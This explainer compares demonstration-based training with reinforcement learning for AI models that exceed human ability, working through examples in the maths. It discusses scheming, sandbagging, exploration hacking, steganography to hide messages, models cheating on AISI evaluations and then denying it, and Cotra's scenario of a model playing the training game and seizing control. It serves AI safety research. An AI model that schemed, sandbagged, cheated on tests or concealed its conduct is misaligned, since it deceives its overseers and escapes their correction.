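# Why training may rely more on reinforcement learning than on demonstrations as AI models exceed human ability

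## Demonstrations, rewards and slack in training

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers shape its behavior in two main ways. They can give it demonstrations, which are examples of good behavior that it learns to reproduce, or they can use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. RL needs only a way to recognize a good result, while demonstrations need someone who can already produce one. In principle, RL can therefore continue on problems that no human expert could solve, and developers may come to rely on it more as models pass human ability. AI safety researchers disagree about how much that shift would weaken developers' control over what models do.

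### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. At each position in an enormous corpus, training raises the probability the model gives to the token that came next. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). People wrote most of the text in such corpora, though no longer all of it. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists synthetic data alongside internet text and other datasets.

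A model fresh from pretraining mostly just continues text. If a user asks it for the capital of France, it may carry on with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer instead. Developers pair prompts with target answers and train the model to give high probability to each token of the answer. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually mask the prompt so that the model learns to predict only answers. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, as few as 10,000 human-written examples were enough for state-of-the-art results. Large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks, so even at this stage the demonstrations often come from another model.

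RL comes next, and it needs a grader (a program, a model or a person) to score each attempt. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this stage, Verma (2026) distinguishes training against a learned judge of human preferences from training against a program, such as a unit test that runs the model's code.

Real pipelines are more complicated than this order suggests. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, has eight stages: fine-tuning on about nine million samples, then RL for reasoning, for coding and for following instructions, then three stages for agents that use tools, and finally RLHF for open-ended quality, where no hard verifier exists. DeepSeek fine-tuned a separate specialist for each domain, applied RL to each specialist, and then trained a single model to match them all. This last step was a form of imitation in which the teachers were models already trained with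 RL.

### One coding task, two update rules

A simple example is the task of writing a Python function that returns True for leap years. Century years count only if they are divisible by 400, so a correct body is `return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`. The grader tests the function on 2024, 1900 and 2000, for which it should return True, False and True.

In supervised fine-tuning the model receives the correct line as its target. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T$ for the tokens of the target, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The loss is

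$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

and training changes the parameters so as to lower it. Suppose the model, having got as far as `year % 4 == 0`, would end the line there with probability 0.7 and write `and` with probability 0.2. The token `and` then adds −ln 0.2, about 1.6, to the loss. A token that the model already predicts with probability 0.99 adds 0.01. The pressure falls at the very place where the model was about to leave out the century rule.

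In RL nobody shows the model that line. It writes an attempt $y$ of its own, the grader returns a reward $r$, and the parameters move by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the basic policy-gradient update, known as REINFORCE. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes a token more likely, and the factor in front of it sets how far to move and which way. The step size is $\alpha$, and $b$ is a baseline, in the simplest case the average reward over a batch of attempts. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy.

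Suppose the model makes four attempts. Three read `return year % 4 == 0` and fail on 1900; one includes the century rule and passes. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the baseline is 0.25. Every token of the passing attempt gets the multiplier +0.75, and every token of each failing attempt gets −0.25, including the correct `year % 4 == 0`. Summed over the four attempts, the pushes on that shared opening cancel (0.75 less three times 0.25), leaving a push toward `and` and away from stopping. Comparing attempts can therefore locate the error even though each attempt gets only a single score, but the
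 result is this clear only because the attempts diverge at one point. Long attempts differ in hundreds of places, most of them unrelated to why one passed. If all four attempts fail, the multiplier $r - b$ is zero for each of them and the model learns nothing from the batch.

The two rules share the same gradient term. The policy-gradient update becomes the supervised one when $r - b$ equals 1 and the target answer replaces the model's own attempt. The rules differ in where the text comes from and what multiplies the gradient term, and the size of the correction depends on both.

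### Three distinctions that often run together

Fine-tuning on human answers differs from RL on test results in at least three ways, though discussions of "imitation versus RL" tend to treat them as one. Other methods combine the features of the two in different ways.

One difference is who supplies the target answer. For demonstrations, a programmer or a stronger model can write the leap-year function. In outcome RL, where the score depends only on the final result, nobody writes a target answer. Somebody still has to write the tests, so human judgment enters through the grader even when no human could have produced the answer.

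Training signals also differ in how much information they give per attempt. A dense signal gives some at every token or step, while a sparse one gives a single score for the whole attempt, regardless of length. A denser signal isn't necessarily more accurate. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) contrasts a verifier, whose one score reflects whether the answer is right, with a teacher model, whose feedback covers every possible next token but isn't checked against the outcome. Process rewards fall in between, with an overseer scoring each step by how good it looks. Some algorithms also turn a sparse reward into separate values for each token. Proximal policy optimization, as Lambert describes it, trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from each point in the text. This spreads the information across tokens, but each attempt still receives only one external score.

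Training methods also differ in whose text the model trains on. On-policy training uses text that the current model produced, and off-policy training uses text from elsewhere. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses chess to explain why this matters. It compares on-policy RL to playing games without a coach and hearing only who won, and off-policy imitation to watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions that a novice seldom reaches. Similarly, a model that has seen only its teacher's text can make an early mistake that the teacher never makes, and then drift further and further from anything it saw in training.

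Distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's output, can combine features of learning from demonstrations and learning from rewards. Usually the student learns from text the teacher wrote. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) treats supervised fine-tuning as a special case of this, in which the student is given only the token the teacher picked and not the teacher's probabilities for the others. In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher grades each token. Thinking Machines gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a small model treated as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the misleading lines of thought, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier text. An outcome grader would have looked only at the final answer. The teacher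 can even be the same model with extra information, such as feedback on its attempt. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) and other work call this self-distillation.

| Method | Who supplies the target | Signal | Whose text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly human authors | Dense, every token | Off-policy |
| Fine-tuning on human answers | A human | Dense, every token | Off-policy |
| Distillation from another model | A model | Dense, every token | Off-policy if the teacher writes, on-policy if the student does |
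| Outcome RL | Nobody; a grader scores the result | Sparse, one score per attempt | On-policy |
| Process RL | Nobody; a grader scores the steps | Fairly dense, one score per step | On-policy |

### Reward hacking, reward-seeking and scheming

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For the leap-year task, `return year in (2000, 2024)` passes all three tests but gives the wrong answer for 2028. Developers may see the reward rise while accuracy falls, as it did for 1,302 steps in a training run Verma reports. Calling this reward hacking does not imply a motive. A model can find the shortcut by chance while sampling, and RL will strengthen it whether or not the model has any concept of a test.

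A reward-seeking model chooses its actions according to what it believes its grader will reward. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether models might fake good behavior during training, compares such a model to an employee who values good performance reviews for their own sake. The employee may well make good widgets, as long as the reviewers can tell good widgets from bad.

Scheming is behaving well in training as a strategy to gain or keep power for aims the developers did not intend. In a toy example that Carlsmith borrows from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), developers train a robot to go to location A, but its long-term goal is to reach location B. The robot goes to A throughout training so that training won't change its goal, then heads for B once the updates stop. Until then it can behave exactly like a reward-seeker, so good behavior in training does little to distinguish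 the two. The idea also applies outside RL, because Carlsmith uses "reward" to mean any feedback signal that training uses to update a model, including error in predicting the next token.

Carlsmith knew of no case in which scheming had arisen naturally, but still estimated a probability of about 25 percent that a goal-directed model trained with baseline methods, if it understood its own situation and was somewhat more capable than humans, would perform well in substantial part because it was scheming. A later essay, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, described the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 as somewhat reassuring because it showed no traces of scheming in regular training environments. This is evidence against scheming, but only to the extent that such models write down the reasoning that drives their behavior.

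### Slack

Whether training would weed out a schemer depends partly on slack, which is how far a model's reward can fall short of the best it could get before training changes the model. Carlsmith (2023) introduces the idea in *On "slack" in training* by comparing two firms. One is an intense financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind in generating profits, so the employees who remain will care about profits, or at least about the profits their supervisors think they generate. The other lets its staff drink martinis at lunch and pursue pet projects, provided they sometimes bring in some money, so knowing that someone has kept a job there reveals much less about their motives.

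The same goes for models. Suppose developers train a model to help with science and it acquires a general drive of curiosity. Curiosity will sometimes lead it away from the most helpful action. Low-slack training would penalize each lapse, while high-slack training might let the drive survive. Scheming also diverts some of a model's reasoning from its task. Carlsmith roughly estimates that if a network can perform 10,000 serial steps per input and needs ten of them to conclude that it should play along with training, the overhead is about 0.1 percent of its computation. Low-slack training might select against even that small overhead. With more slack, its effect would be swamped by larger incidental factors, such as how much room for written reasoning the developers happened to allow or how early they stopped the run.

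Slack is distinct from the variety of situations that training includes, though the two are easy to confuse. Carlsmith imagines rewarding a model for collecting gold coins in environments where coins are the only gold things. A model that pursues gold of any kind earns full reward there, so training can't distinguish it from one that pursues coins, however strong the pressure. To separate the two, developers have to add a new situation, such as one where a gold cupcake is easier to reach than the coin. Likewise, if the leap-year tests did not include the year 1900, `return year % 4 == 0` would score perfectly and even the strictest training would not correct it. Low slack therefore rules out models that earn less reward than they could, but not models whose aims happen to coincide with the reward in every case they have met.

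Carlsmith is tentative about how much slack actual training leaves. It probably varies by stage, and "naively" pretraining looks to leave less slack than RL fine-tuning. The essay does not argue for this at length, but an obvious reason would be that pretraining provides a signal on every one of trillions of tokens. Developers may also be able to reduce slack by training for longer and on more data. Carlsmith leans toward wanting less slack, because it gives more confidence about what sort of model training will produce. He regards it as wishful thinking to hope that a loosely trained model will stray from a flawed reward in just the direction its developers would like.

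These judgments rest on the notion of slack. Carlsmith admits to having no good way to make it much more precise, and also admits that thinking in terms of slack may turn out to be misleading. Part of the problem is that slack is defined by comparing the reward a model gets with the reward it could have got, and developers observe only the reward it gets.

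## The argument that correction weakens as danger grows

Suppose a company wants its model to outline a proof of a conjecture that has defeated every mathematician. Nobody can write the outline for the model to copy, so the company has to let the model make attempts and reward the ones that work. The argument for expecting trouble generalizes from cases like this:

1. Supervised targets are only as good as whoever or whatever makes them.
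2. To train a model past that level, developers must use rewards for outcomes.
3. Outcome rewards correct a model less reliably than supervised targets do.
4. Scheming becomes more dangerous as models become more able.

If all of this is true, the kind of training that corrects models least will dominate just when correction matters most. Some researchers also think that imitation is safe in a way that other training is not. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they rebut six arguments to the contrary. Even if they are right, this is little reassurance about models whose most advanced abilities come from something other than imitation.

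### What is conceptual and what is empirical

The claim about supervised targets is mostly conceptual, because it follows from the loss function. If a source gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$, a model $\pi$ trained on many such answers has an average loss of

$$H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the source is and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the source's. It is zero only when the model matches the source exactly, including its mistakes. Suppose 30 percent of the programmers who wrote leap-year functions for the training set forgot the century rule. A model that forgets it 30 percent of the time has an average loss of 0.61 at that point in the line. A model that remembers it 99 percent of the time writes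 correct code more often but has a higher average loss, 1.39.

The demonstrations need not come from people. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that developers can apply the same loss to answers that people wrote, answers that a search procedure found, or a model's own answers filtered by reward. A trained model may also perform better than its source, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization, but whether it does is an empirical question. In *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, the AI safety group Redwood Research says it thinks relying on this is dangerous if the model is scheming. In Redwood's account, imitation guarantees performance only up to the level shown in the data or the level the model can imitate, whichever is lower. A model that plays chess like a grandmaster after training on grandmasters'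 moves may have been able to play better all along.

The step from there to outcome rewards is also partly conceptual. If no trusted source is good enough, the obvious place to get better answers is the model's own attempts. Redwood gives the example of AlphaGo, which reached superhuman strength at Go by training on games it had generated. Developers still have to decide how to choose among the attempts. They could score the steps of an attempt as well as its result, or turn the best attempts into new supervised targets. The case for rewarding outcomes depends on success being easier to recognize than to produce. In a discussion of *RL but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that keeping an AI close to human behavior works only until someone wants it to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another doubted that imitation is more limited in this respect, since past rewards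 don't always extend to new situations either. The reply was that reward generalizes further than behavior. For example, a person can reasonably reward a win at chess, whatever moves produced it.

How far outcome rewards can replace demonstrations is an empirical question, and the answer varies by field. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how models now learn with less human input. Programs can check answers in mathematics and run tests on code, but creative writing and long interactions with tools often have several acceptable results, and no program can settle which is best. Developers can use a learned reward model or a language model to judge these results, but the scores are only a proxy for what the developers want. The survey warns that such feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

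Whether outcome rewards correct a model less reliably than demonstrations is almost entirely an empirical question, but there are reasons to expect that they do. Outcome rewards are sparse and provide no signal when every attempt fails. Carlsmith also tentatively thinks that RL fine-tuning leaves more slack than pretraining. In another post, *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, Carlsmith distinguishes tasks that people can perform from tasks they can only check. When people can perform a task, they can train the model toward the actions it should have taken. An example of a task they can only check is hacking a computer that its owners don't know how to hack, and that will display a blue banana only if somebody succeeds. Anyone can see whether the banana is there, but if the model shows them only failed attempts, they have nothing to reward and don't know what a successful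 attempt would look like.

A more able schemer can, by definition, do more damage and hide its intentions better, but whether more able models scheme more often is an empirical question. The nearest evidence is about cheating, which is not the same as scheming. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 tests each. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or working around network restrictions, but the stronger models did not cheat more often than the weaker ones. AISI attributed the differences more to how developers had trained the models than to raw ability. It does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone. It still expects cheating to become more worrying as ability grows, because a stronger model could find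 ways to cheat that nobody foresaw or work harder to hide its cheating. The premise strictly requires only that the problem become more severe with ability, which can happen even if it does not become more frequent.

### Where human demonstrations and ratings give out

Redwood Research's January 2025 blog post *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes when human correction stops working. It discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, perhaps to look harmless in a safety test. To find out what the model can really do, developers may train it on the task and see how far its performance rises. The result is good evidence only if underperforming lowers the model's reward or raises its loss, and training then removes the underperformance.

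Human demonstrations stop penalizing underperformance when demonstrators can't match what the model could do in deployment. A model that holds back to the human level then matches its training targets, so training doesn't push it to improve. Human ratings stop penalizing underperformance when graders can't tell a weaker attempt from the model's best. Ratings may keep working for some time after demonstrations have failed. Once both have failed, training may instead teach the model to exploit the graders' mistakes.

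A model may outperform a person working at the same speed before either limit applies. A person can spend a forty-hour week constructing or evaluating an action that an AI agent produced in five minutes, which gives the person 480 times as long as the agent. For this reason, Redwood suggests that general human inferiority might become a problem only when models are highly superhuman. But a week of an expert's time might buy only one training example. Redwood worries that developers may be able to afford only a handful of demonstrations, and that models may not learn enough from so few through supervised training.

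Demonstrations can also fall short much earlier, on tasks that people do well, because the best method for a model may differ from the human one. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did and wrote out a great deal of reasoning. An agent that works by quick trial and error could do much worse if developers trained it to copy a careful engineer who tests the code twice a day. A model's knowledge can also give it an advantage. For instance, it might recognize who runs an anonymous Twitter account from the style of the posts, which a hurried human safety tester would be unlikely to find out.

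RL can in principle discover such inhuman strategies, but there may be too many to search through. Redwood gives the example of steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking text. There are many ways to do it, and people may not be able to guess which ones a particular model is good at.

Even a sound training signal might not remove the underperformance. Redwood is fairly hopeful about supervised training, because the thought "this is an evaluation, so I should do badly" is simple and a few examples might be enough to remove it, just as a few examples are enough to stop a model from refusing requests. But a model that rarely sandbags hardly affects the average loss, so the habit could survive. RL has these weaknesses and is also vulnerable to exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying the strategies that training would reinforce. Overseers can respond by telling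 the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. This seems to work well for the crudest cases, but it helps least with strategies that people would never have thought of. Redwood calls the effectiveness of the whole procedure "a messy empirical question".

### An early version of the worry

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published in 2022 before the release of ChatGPT, imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to automate scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at their computers. It then learns by RL on tasks that range from math puzzles to business advice, with human judgments supplying much of the reward. Cotra calls this method human feedback on diverse tasks. The scenario assumes that the method can produce a model capable of frontier research,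 that Magma is racing to build the most powerful model it can, and that its safety work consists mainly of correcting the bad behavior its staff can see.

By the end of its training, Alex understands how people evaluate it, so it can tell when honesty would reduce its reward. Cotra asks the reader to imagine the Catholic Church training such a model in the 1400s. If the model discovered that the earth goes round the sun, it would probably score higher by keeping quiet. Magma's evaluators have blind spots too, and Alex learns to look as good to them as possible, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". Alex would behave in exactly the same way in the lab whether it cared only about reward, wanted to help people, or had some much stranger aim, because playing along earns the most reward in every case.

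Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands of copies or more, which do research faster than people can follow. Humans still give rewards, but they increasingly base them on crude signs such as whether profits are rising. Cotra argues that seizing control eventually becomes the best way for Alex to get reward and to serve most other aims it might have. If Magma caught an early attempt and penalized it, Alex would probably learn to wait for a better opportunity.

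Cotra did not think events would go exactly like this, and expected slower progress with no clean line between training and deployment. The scenario is also partly out of date, because Alex's training centers on human judgment, while much of the progress that Yang and colleagues describe came from rewards that a program can compute. This change is not obviously an improvement by Cotra's reasoning, since she thought human feedback was dangerous but still better than fully automated rewards.

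A deeper difference is that "correction" means different things in the scenario and the numbered argument. In the numbered argument, outcome rewards correct too weakly, while in Cotra's scenario they correct very effectively, but toward whatever pleases the evaluators. Cotra thought it brittle to bet that training would be powerful enough to produce a model like Alex and yet leave it honest when honesty earned less reward. More reliable correction of this sort would make Alex better at the training game.

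### Three meanings of "correctable"

A model might be called correctable if training can make it behave as wanted on the training inputs. Researchers can test this by building a model that misbehaves, training it, and measuring what it does. There is a strong case for demonstrations here, because RL has to wait for the model to produce something worth rewarding. The premise about outcome rewards is most plausible under this meaning of "correctable".

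Even so, behavior that training forces on a model may not extend far beyond the training text, because models may be able to tell their own writing from someone else's. The January 2025 post from Redwood Research quotes the researcher Fabien Roger, who suggests that a schemer with this ability could imitate human text as well as it can during training, then behave badly whenever it notices that it is writing the text itself. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes a similar difficulty for RL. Developers who catch a model misbehaving over a long series of actions will want to reinforce a better series. But if the model can recognize that it did not produce the better series, reinforcing it might not change how the model acts on its own.

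"Correctable" can also mean that overseers can tell when behavior is wrong. This depends much more on the task and the grader than on the update rule, so the relevant evidence is how often tests, graders and monitors miss errors. Demonstrations have no general advantage here. A program that checks every step of a formal proof may well be more trustworthy than an expert whose worked example contains an unnoticed slip. Neither method provides a reliable way to judge a twenty-year business plan. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) assumes that people can no longer reliably evaluate or train systems that surpass them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make present systems easy to monitor are weakening. In the earlier cheating tests, models that were asked about their conduct admitted wrongdoing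 less than half the time, according to Help Net Security.

Finally, a model might be correctable in the sense that training can change the aim behind its behavior. Demonstrations lose much of their apparent advantage here. If a schemer copies every demonstration perfectly, its probabilities match those of the source, so the divergence in the loss is zero. The average gradient is then also zero, and training leaves the schemer's aim unchanged. Adding demonstrations, however good, makes no difference as long as the schemer can copy them. Overseers see nothing wrong because the schemer behaves exactly as the developers wanted on the training inputs.

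A model that has been sandbagging differs because good demonstrations do force something inside it to change, though it is unclear what. Redwood Research distinguishes a "global" decision about whether to sandbag at all from a "local" one about whether to sandbag on a particular type of input. Training on grandmasters' moves might reverse the global decision, or it might only teach the model not to sandbag at chess.

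Experiments with implanted misbehavior give some support to both possibilities. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that such misbehavior has sometimes been very easy to remove. Some smaller models lost the behavior after training that did not target it. But *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* found that models able to distinguish training from deployment could perform well during training and continue sandbagging afterward. These experiments can't settle whether an aim that developed over the whole course of training would be harder or easier to remove than an implanted habit.

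The argument therefore needs separate evidence about a model's behavior and about its aims. For example, if demonstrations restore a sandbagging model's performance on math problems, that is good evidence about forced behavior but much weaker evidence about aims. The difference may not matter where deployment closely resembles training, since good behavior might then be all that developers need, but it matters a great deal in situations they can't rehearse. As Cotra observed, nobody can safely train a model in circumstances where it really could take over.

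### A proof strategy that no mathematician could write

The company with the unsolved conjecture could start by fine-tuning its model on outlines that mathematicians wrote for theorems they had already proved. The model would learn what an outline looks like and might generalize to the new problem. But suppose its best route to a proof is quite unlike a human one, such as a division into thousands of cases that no person could keep in mind. Nothing in the demonstrations would encourage that approach, and trying it on the old theorems would increase the model's loss.

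The company could instead ask mathematicians to rate how promising the outlines look, but the mathematicians might prefer a familiar approach that fails to a strange one that succeeds. In *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, Carlsmith sees the same problem in using AI for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. If people can't check which ideas will work, they can only train a model to produce ideas that look good to them.

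Requiring the model to turn its outline into a complete formal proof provides a better reward, because a program can then check every step. The mathematicians no longer need to understand the strategy to know that it worked. Getting a first success is the hard part. Suppose the model finds a proof once in a thousand attempts and the company samples 64 attempts for each update. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.999^{64}$, or about 6 percent, so the model learns nothing from the other 94 percent of batches.

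Now suppose that the model can already produce a proof but withholds it in all but one of every million attempts. The company would still see batch after batch of failures, so it could not easily tell that the model was holding back. It would also have no demonstration it could use to train the model to give the proof.

If the model does produce a proof that passes the check, the company is in a much better position. It can reinforce the attempt and then use the proof as a supervised target, which lets it force the behavior on that problem. It knows the proof is valid, but not whether the model held back a more general one. It still has very little idea why the model produced the proof, because a reward-seeker and a schemer that hopes to win its developers' trust could submit the same proof and receive the same score.

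### The main replies

- Search, filtering by reward, or a copy of the model with extra information can supply detailed targets without human experts, so the quality of the targets can rise along with the models.
- Developers can keep RL short-sighted, so that a model gains nothing from long-term plans, or keep the model close to human imitation while RL improves it.
- People can use AI help to check work that they couldn't check alone, and Carlsmith suggests that each gain of this kind could make still harder tasks checkable.
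- A schemer may not dare to sandbag, because it can't be sure which tasks people already know how to perform with the help of other AIs, and a wrong guess would expose it to supervised training.
- Weak correction and great danger may not arrive together, since scheming could become dangerous while demonstrations still do most of the correcting, or outcome training could become more reliable before then.

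## The reply that detailed training targets can be made without human experts

Models can help produce detailed training targets even for tasks that no human can demonstrate, such as finding a proof strategy that no mathematician would think of. A model learning such a task therefore need not rely only on whether its attempts pass or fail. If developers can obtain an answer somewhat better than their model would usually give, they can train the model toward it token by token, use the improved model to obtain a better answer still, and so on. The shortage of human experts would then matter much less.

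Several methods work this way. They differ mainly in where the better answer comes from and in how anyone knows that it is better.

### Copying a stronger model

Detailed targets are easiest to make without human experts when another model can already do the task. DeepSeek fine-tuned small open models on about 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these models did better than the small models DeepSeek had tried to train directly with RL. On-policy distillation can be even more efficient. Thinking Machines cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models. The developers started with a small model that scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition. RL raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800.

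If $y$ is text that the student wrote and $\pi_T$ is the teacher, a common loss for this method is

$$\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Thinking Machines calls this measure "unhackable" because a low value always means the student is doing what the teacher would probably do. That is reassuring only if the teacher behaves well. If the teacher games its tests, the student will learn to game them too, and may pick up other unintended traits.

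Distillation has become a standard way to finish training a model. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the final training loss as a weighted sum of such divergences from more than ten specialist teachers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two experts, one for reasoning and agentic work and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using seven specialists and turning off grading by the environment during this stage, so the loss included no outcome reward.

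Outcome rewards were still important, but they were applied before that last stage, to the models that the student learned from. Outcome RL had trained six of Motif 3's seven teachers, and DeepSeek's specialists had also gone through RL. A student that combines several specialists may be more capable overall than any of them, but in each field the loss trains it only to match the specialist. Distillation therefore transfers abilities that some model already has, and developers of the strongest model in a field have no better model to copy.

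### Copying a model's own successes

Developers can train a model on its own best work instead of on human demonstrations. In expert iteration, a model makes many attempts at each problem, a checker picks out the successes, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce them. The improved model then makes the next set of attempts. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports a simple version in which small models wrote 64 solutions to each problem in a set of grade-school math problems. The experimenters kept the solutions with the right final answer, removed duplicates and fine-tuned on the rest. Researchers originally developed expert iteration for board games, where the "expert" was the network combined with a search through possible moves. AlphaGo Zero learned in much the same way.

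Larger projects also use this method. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes four rounds of collecting correct answers from the latest RL-trained model and adding them to the fine-tuning data for the next. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes drawing four attempts per question from an RL-trained model, filtering them, and retraining from a clean checkpoint on the roughly one million examples that remained.

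This looks like learning from demonstrations, since every token of a successful attempt becomes a target. Mathematically it is very close to outcome RL. If $r_i$ is 1 for an attempt that passes and 0 for one that fails, the first fine-tuning step on the successes moves the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_i r_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

which is the REINFORCE update with the baseline set to zero. In the leap-year example, the one attempt with the century rule gets a multiplier of 1, and the three failures get 0 where RL would have pushed them down. The checker still contributes only one bit per attempt. If all the attempts fail, there is nothing to copy. And if one of them reads `return year in (2000, 2024)`, it passes the three tests and becomes a demonstration, which the model then learns token by token.

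Discarding the failures also has a drawback. In *Echo Chamber*, expert iteration consistently did worse than the RL algorithm proximal policy optimization, though the comparison covered only models of up to a billion parameters. One remedy is to let the model repair its failures. *AuXSpec* (2026), which turns descriptions of programs into formal specifications, gives the model a judge's reasons for each rejection and up to eight rounds to fix its output. In one stage this produced 2,268 acceptable results, of which only 685 had passed on the first try. A checker that explains its rejections can thus yield several times as many targets as one that only passes or fails outputs.

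### People working with AI assistants

Expert iteration needs a checker, and many important tasks don't have one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks such as designing a transit system, where a person can neither demonstrate a very good answer nor reliably recognize one. It proposes iterated amplification, which gets better answers by having a person work with several copies of the model.

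The person receives a question and breaks it into easier subquestions. Copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the results into an answer to the original question. The model then learns by supervised training to give that answer on its own. At first its answers to subquestions are useless, and it learns only what the person can do alone. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model learns from those answers. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it generates most of the training data. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

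Christiano and colleagues describe iterated amplification as very similar to expert iteration, except that it has no external reward. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person splits up questions and combines the answers. The method is therefore the clearest challenge to the premise that training beyond the level of available experts requires outcome rewards.

The evidence for this method was limited to five toy problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items has been repeated up to 64 times. To find its position after 16 shuffles, for example, one could ask for its position after eight and then ask where an item in that position would be after eight more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. It needed only tens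 of thousands of examples of how to split up a problem, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of true answers. But a hard-coded algorithm took the person's place, so the experiments provide good evidence about whether such training is stable but very little about whether people can divide up real problems in this way. Christiano and colleagues also suspected that in many important applications they would use the person and assistants to learn a reward function, and then train the model with RL to maximize it.

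The method also requires a person working with models to outperform a single model, because otherwise the model has nothing to learn from the team. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes results on AI-assisted oversight as promising but mixed. In one case, a model called CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone, so adding a person in such a case would not improve the training targets.

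People might still contribute criticism, which is less demanding than writing an answer. A reader who couldn't have written a proof may still be able to point out that its third step assumes the conclusion. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker supervisor comments on a stronger model's attempt. The method filters out unhelpful comments and trains the stronger model on what it learns from the rest. The stronger model's performance on reasoning and alignment benchmarks improved over successive rounds.

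### Self-Distillation Policy Optimization

A model can often do better with a good hint than alone, and self-distillation uses this. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (January 2026), Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). They argue that the main limitation of outcome RL is that it reduces all the environment's feedback to a single number. When code crashes, for instance, the environment usually reports the line and the type of error, but ordinary RL ignores this information.

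SDPO repeats the following steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at a question $x$.
2. The environment runs each attempt $y$ and returns feedback $f$, such as an error message. If another attempt in the group succeeded, the feedback includes it as a sample solution.
3. The same model reads the question and the feedback, and the algorithm computes what probabilities it would now give at each token of the original attempt. It does not write a new one.
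4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback toward its probabilities with the feedback.

The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \mathrm{stopgrad}\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where "stopgrad" means that the update treats the informed probabilities as fixed. Otherwise the teacher could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. In practice Hübotter and colleagues also make the teacher change more slowly than the student, because training eventually broke down when they didn't.

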